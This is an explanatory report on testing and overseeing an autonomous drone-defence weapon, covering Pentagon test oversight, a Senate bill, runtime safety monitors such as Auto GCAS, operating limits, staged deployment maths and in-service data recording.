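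DOT&E might not oversee a weapon like the battery. Many newer programmes use a fast route called middle-tier acquisition, and by February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 of them. Staff told GAO that the armed services might be using fast routes to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 would still require the battery to be tested, but it requires an independent evaluation by DOT&E only for weapons that DOT&E oversees. Without that evaluation, the service buying the battery would largely judge its own evidence.

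The staff cuts could also weaken the rules on later changes. The directive leaves it to DOT&E to order data collection after the initial operational test and to order tests of new operating states. An understaffed office may not notice that a software update has created a new operating state.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. According to the August letter, the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes. In June, the office was analysing its own workload.

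### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The public could read in these reports about problems such as the F-35's unstable software. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says readers now need a Pentagon-issued access card. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses.

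The concern is reasonable, since AI can combine scattered details from many documents much faster than a person can. But removing the links does little to protect information that anyone could have copied for years. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) says the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses. The group has posted its own copies.

POGO also argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified annual report without restrictions on its distribution. Another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. In the August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by 26 August. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so.

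Losing the public reports would matter to testers as well as voters. An engineer at a small company building a drone-defence battery may not have the access card needed to read restricted reports, but could learn from public ones how another programme's software update broke functions that used to work. If future reports stay restricted, fewer outsiders will be able to check whether the Pentagon's evidence is improving.

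### Pressure for speed

Counter-drone weapons are under particular pressure to reach troops quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The memo followed a surge of unauthorised drone flights over US bases.

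Officials should record the risk of waiting, but they also need an estimate of the risk of acting to compare it with. If a battery meets 1,000 aircraft a year, a failure rate at the permitted limit would cause one wrongful engagement every ten years, while the height fault would cause one every two years. If officials have to explain each refusal but not each approval, they will have a reason to approve weapons on weaker evidence.

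The software may also change more often. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" in August 2026. The guidance set procedures for developing software with the help of AI and took effect on 8 September.

If AI tools let the battery's programmers release a new version every week, the laboratory could keep up, because it could repeat its 940 combination tests in about 16 hours. The 60 live trials take six days at ten a day, so the range would have to work almost without a break, and the budget pays for only one such series. Most versions would therefore enter service on laboratory and simulation evidence, plus an argument that the latest change did not affect anything the live trials had checked.

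The directive's rule for updates could also miss new interactions. It requires testers to show that critical safety features have not degraded. An update might create a new interaction between the stop command, the interrogator and the flight-list check even if each still works as before. Testers would need to update the hazard analysis as well as repeat the old tests.

### The Coons-Reed bill

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026 by Senators Christopher Coons and Jack Reed, would put much of the directive into law. The bill copies most of the directive's testing rules nearly word for word, including the analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour and the tests of new operating states, but it also changes several important points.

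| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and other military AI |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who reviews | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman each time | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
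| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Who must ensure proper testing | Shared among several offices and the armed services | The director of DOT&E |

The three-year limit would help with gradual changes. A series of small updates, none substantial enough to require a new review under the directive, could add up to a very different weapon. But giving the decision to one under secretary would exclude the policy and acquisition officials who now have to agree.

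The bill would make the director of DOT&E responsible for testing every system it covers, including those not on the office's oversight list. This would close the gap for middle-tier programmes but would give far more work to an office with 30 civilian positions. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress until 2037 and forbid the Pentagon from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

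Like the directive, the bill requires "sufficient confidence" without giving a number. It would set up a working group to issue safety standards, which might include a number.

The bill as drafted would add no safeguards for the drone-defence battery, because it exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by equipment. This exemption is broader than the directive's because it doesn't require the weapon to be defending an occupied site or a crewed vehicle, and it removes the bill's testing requirements as well as its reviews. The battery's testing would still depend on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change.

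The published draft went no further than referral to a Senate committee, and it is unclear whether the bill has advanced since June.

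## Limiting and watching for what testing missed

Officials who field a weapon as complicated as the drone-defence battery should assume that some dangerous interactions will enter service with it. Even thorough safety assessments can be badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as an example. A fairly small doubt can also outweigh an impressive claim. Strigini (2025) imagines engineers who are 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but who concede that it might fail once in 100 if they are wrong. The overall chance of failure per mission is then

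0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt.

Designers and commanders can reduce the harm from an unknown fault by overriding dangerous commands automatically, restricting how troops use the weapon, and fielding a few copies before the rest.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance adds a simple, separately checked monitor to a complex controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout operation:

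1. The main controller, which may be a pilot, an ordinary program or a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the system, and whether a simple backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If the backup could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch blocks the command and the backup takes over until the danger has passed.

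The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*, it is safe at distance *d* only while its speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a car 100 metres from the wall must be travelling at no more than 40 metres per second to stop in time.

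The monitor blocks a dangerous command whether it came from a coding mistake, an unconscious pilot or a coincidence of ten conditions. Engineers also don't have to re-verify the monitor when they change the main controller, so the method suits software that changes often. The guarantee holds only if the monitor's sensors work and its model of the system's motion is accurate.

Some versions adjust a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching to a backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this approach to the X-62A.

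### The Air Force's ground-collision system

The best-known military example is Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16s in 2014. It stops pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

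In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in an earlier case the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives lower figures of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the paper is older. It estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of pilot deaths from ground collisions. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get it next.

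Neither count of saves includes false activations, and it is unclear how many have occurred. The designers tried hard to prevent them. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which they can do.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Edwards Air Force Base describes later adjustments to the predictions and height margins intended to reduce nuisance activations further.

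### Why target identity is harder to monitor

Auto GCAS works well partly because terrain stays where the map shows it. The system can measure the aircraft's height and speed, and it has a manoeuvre that is nearly always safer than hitting the ground.

A monitor for the battery would have to determine whether a target was friendly, and it might have only the radio replies, flight list and camera that the controller already uses. Suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of the random errors that engineers plant in the controller. If it caught the same share of errors from the height fault, uncaught errors would fall from one in 2,000 encounters to one in 200,000. But a monitor that made the same height comparison as the controller would catch none of them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the similar point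 that nobody can estimate how effective a driverless car's monitor is without considering the particular car it protects.

Designers could add an independent source of information, such as a receiver for the position broadcasts that many civilian aircraft send. That would help protect airliners, but military aircraft often turn these broadcasts off in combat.

A monitor is more useful to the battery when safety does not depend on the target's identity. For example, the stop button could cut power to the firing circuit for ten seconds. This would block the shot caused by the track-number fault, whatever number the radar gave the drone, but the battery could not fire at anything else during that time.

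Holding fire is usually a safe fallback in peacetime, but it may not be during an attack. Suppose the battery meets 1,000 aircraft a year, 100 of them attackers. A monitor that wrongly blocks one justified engagement in 100 would let about one attacker through each year, whereas the height fault would cause a wrongful engagement only once every two years. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors can reopen at every false alarm because passengers can take the stairs. Defenders of a site under attack have no such alternative.

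### How a monitor can create new interactions

A monitor is another component, so it can also take part in dangerous interactions. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it check its inputs and stay inactive if a supporting system has failed. It must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, so pilots could not rely on it to prevent a landing accident like the F-35 crash in Utah.

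Two monitors can also conflict. One that prevents midair collisions might command a descent just as one that prevents ground collisions commands a climb. Designers can combine them into one system that handles both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this takes much more time and money. Keeping them separate and responding to the most urgent danger first is easier to verify, but the aircraft may then cross a boundary that a third monitor was supposed to enforce.

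In the battery, the monitor might block a shot while the controller records a misfire and resends the command through a second launcher. Each part would be following its specification. Testers should therefore include the monitor in the hazard analysis and add "monitor intervenes" to the conditions they combine.

### Limits on place, time, shots and conditions

Commanders can also keep a weapon out of conditions that testers have not examined. If every live trial took place at sites no more than 120 metres above sea level, commanders can restrict the battery to such sites without knowing why height might matter. The restriction would keep the height mismatch within the controller's 150-metre tolerance.

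| Limit | What it removes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Place: low sites only, and no firing towards an air route | The height fault, and most encounters with civilian aircraft | A friendly drone crosses the permitted area |
| Time: restart the computers daily | Faults that need several days of running, like the Patriot's clock error | A restart erases the list of cancelled engagements |
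| Shots: two before a new authorisation | Third and later shots without a new decision | Two wrongful shots |
| Conditions: no firing without the operator's approval in strong jamming | Automatic engagements when jamming may hide a friend | An enemy uses jamming to slow the battery down |

These limits reduce the number of combinations by less than one might expect. In the earlier list of 12 factors with four values each, they exclude the 600-metre site, strong jamming and a week of running. That leaves

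(3/4)³ × 16.8 million ≈ 7.1 million

combinations for automatic firing. The main benefit is that the remaining conditions are closer to those the testers tried.

A limit on shots caps the damage from a recurring fault. Suppose the limit is two shots per authorisation. If eight friendly drones return together and the controller misclassifies them all as attackers, the battery can fire on only two before a person must decide again. But an attack by ten drones would require five authorisations. If each one after the first takes ten seconds, the battery loses 40 seconds, during which a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers two kilometres.

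Limits written into software depend on that software being correct. A mechanical stop that prevents the launcher from turning towards an air route is more reliable than a boundary the controller calculates from its own position and heading.

### How a clean stage supports a larger one

Developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a system only by deploying it, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes. One solution is to field the system in stages. Waymo has expanded city by city and had opened its taxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes a military programme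 at an early stage, in which people supervise AI-capable F-16s in flight.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how much larger the next stage can safely be. Let *P* be the testers' initial belief that the battery has no fault that could cause a wrongful engagement in the planned conditions. Suppose it has completed *T* encounters without one, and the next stage will contain *k* times as many. If a faulty battery fails with probability *q* in each encounter, the chance that the next stage is clean is

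[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*T* + *kT*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*]

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. This is why it counts as "conservative" Bayesian reasoning.

Suppose the testers start out 90 per cent sure that the battery has no such fault, and it then completes 200 clean encounters. The value of *q* that makes a failure most likely in a next stage of 1,000 encounters is about one in 540. A much higher *q* would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would probably not cause one in the next stage either. Even at this worst value, the chance of 1,000 more clean encounters is 94 per cent.

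If each battery meets 1,000 aircraft a year, the army could expand as follows, provided every stage stays clean.

| Stage | Clean encounters so far | Encounters in this stage | Batteries and time | Lowest chance that the stage is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 1 for ten weeks | 90% |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 4 for three months | 94% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 12 for six months | 94% |
| 4 | 7,200 | 36,000 | 36 for a year | 94% |

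By the end, the batteries would have completed 43,200 encounters, more than the 30,000 that the zero-failure formula requires. If the testers' initial belief was justified, the total risk of a wrongful engagement along the way would have been no more than 10 per cent.

Stricter commanders would have to expand more slowly. If they wanted to be 99 per cent sure that the second stage would be clean, the first 200 encounters would support fewer than 60 more. A growing fleet also uses up its allowance sooner. When *k* is five and batteries enter service at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues show that each clean year supports only

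√(*k* + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45

further years, instead of five.

### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation depends on the initial 90 per cent, which must come from analysis and tests done before fielding. Bishop and colleagues think that real confidence in having no faults is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for complex ones that rely on machine learning. They suggest claiming instead that the failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage, though this claim becomes harder to justify as the stages grow.

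Encounters must also be reasonably independent. If the same friendly flights pass the battery every morning, 1,000 encounters may provide little more evidence than a single morning's. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, when independence is not assumed, a cautious estimate of confidence can rise at first and then fall, even though every test succeeds.

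A single wrongful engagement invalidates the argument, because it proves that the battery had a fault. Restarting the count after a repair assumes that the repair worked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an analysis in which Littlewood and Wright found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

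Software updates cause a similar problem. With a new version every week, each battery would meet only about 19 aircraft per version. Earlier evidence still counts in full if engineers can show that an update has not made the battery less safe, but a strong belief that the update is safe may help less than expected. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a driverless car that has driven 69 million miles in one city with no deaths. To support a very demanding claim about a second city or software version, the car would need another 69 million miles, even though the assessors were 80 per cent confident that the new city or version was safer.

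The biggest weakness for weapons is that peacetime service does not expose them to wartime conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which driving conditions change, starting with 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, where it levelled off. The new setting in that example had fewer dangerous situations than the old one, but a battery that goes to war will meet more of them. If the enemy's actions allow it, commanders should therefore treat the first days of combat as a new first stage, with few batteries firing automatically and tight limits on each.

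Some stages can be almost free of risk. For example, the army could send a battery to the plateau with its weapons locked. Within 200 encounters, the height fault would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one decision to fire on a friendly drone. The decision would harm nobody because the weapons were locked, but the army would learn of it only if the battery recorded it.

### What to record in service

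Besides watching for the changes that Directive 3000.09 covers, the battery's owners would need at least these records to recognise a rare interaction.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every encounter, including uneventful ones | Nobody can calculate a failure rate without the total |
| Software version, settings and equipment | A fault may appear only after an update or repair |
| Each sensor's readings, with units, reference points and arrival times | Engineers can find mismatched heights and messages that crossed |
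| Site, weather, jamming, running time and crew workload | Engineers can see which conditions coincided |
| Operator stops, restarts and interventions by a monitor | A safe outcome may hide a failure |
| Disagreements between sources, even when the battery acted correctly | These are usually much more common than wrongful engagements |
| What the aircraft turned out to be | Investigators need it to judge whether the decision was right |

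Disagreements between sources are probably the most useful early warning. Like the flight-list check that engineers could add to the trials, a record of these disagreements could reveal the height fault on the first friendly flight over the plateau. Without that record, the first sign of the fault would be a decision to fire on a friendly drone, which would take an average of 200 encounters to occur.

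Auto GCAS must record data about every activation, but a spokesman for the Air Force Safety Center said that reviewing a possible save could still take up to three months, according to Asia Times. A battery's owners may not be able to wait that long before deciding whether to keep its weapons active.

Someone also has to compare records across the fleet. If 50 batteries each meet 1,000 aircraft a year, a combination that arises once in 2,000 encounters will appear about 25 times a year, but each crew will see it only about once every two years and may dismiss it as a glitch. Commanders should decide before fielding which events will send batteries back to an earlier stage, because after a long run without accidents they will be tempted to explain each one away.
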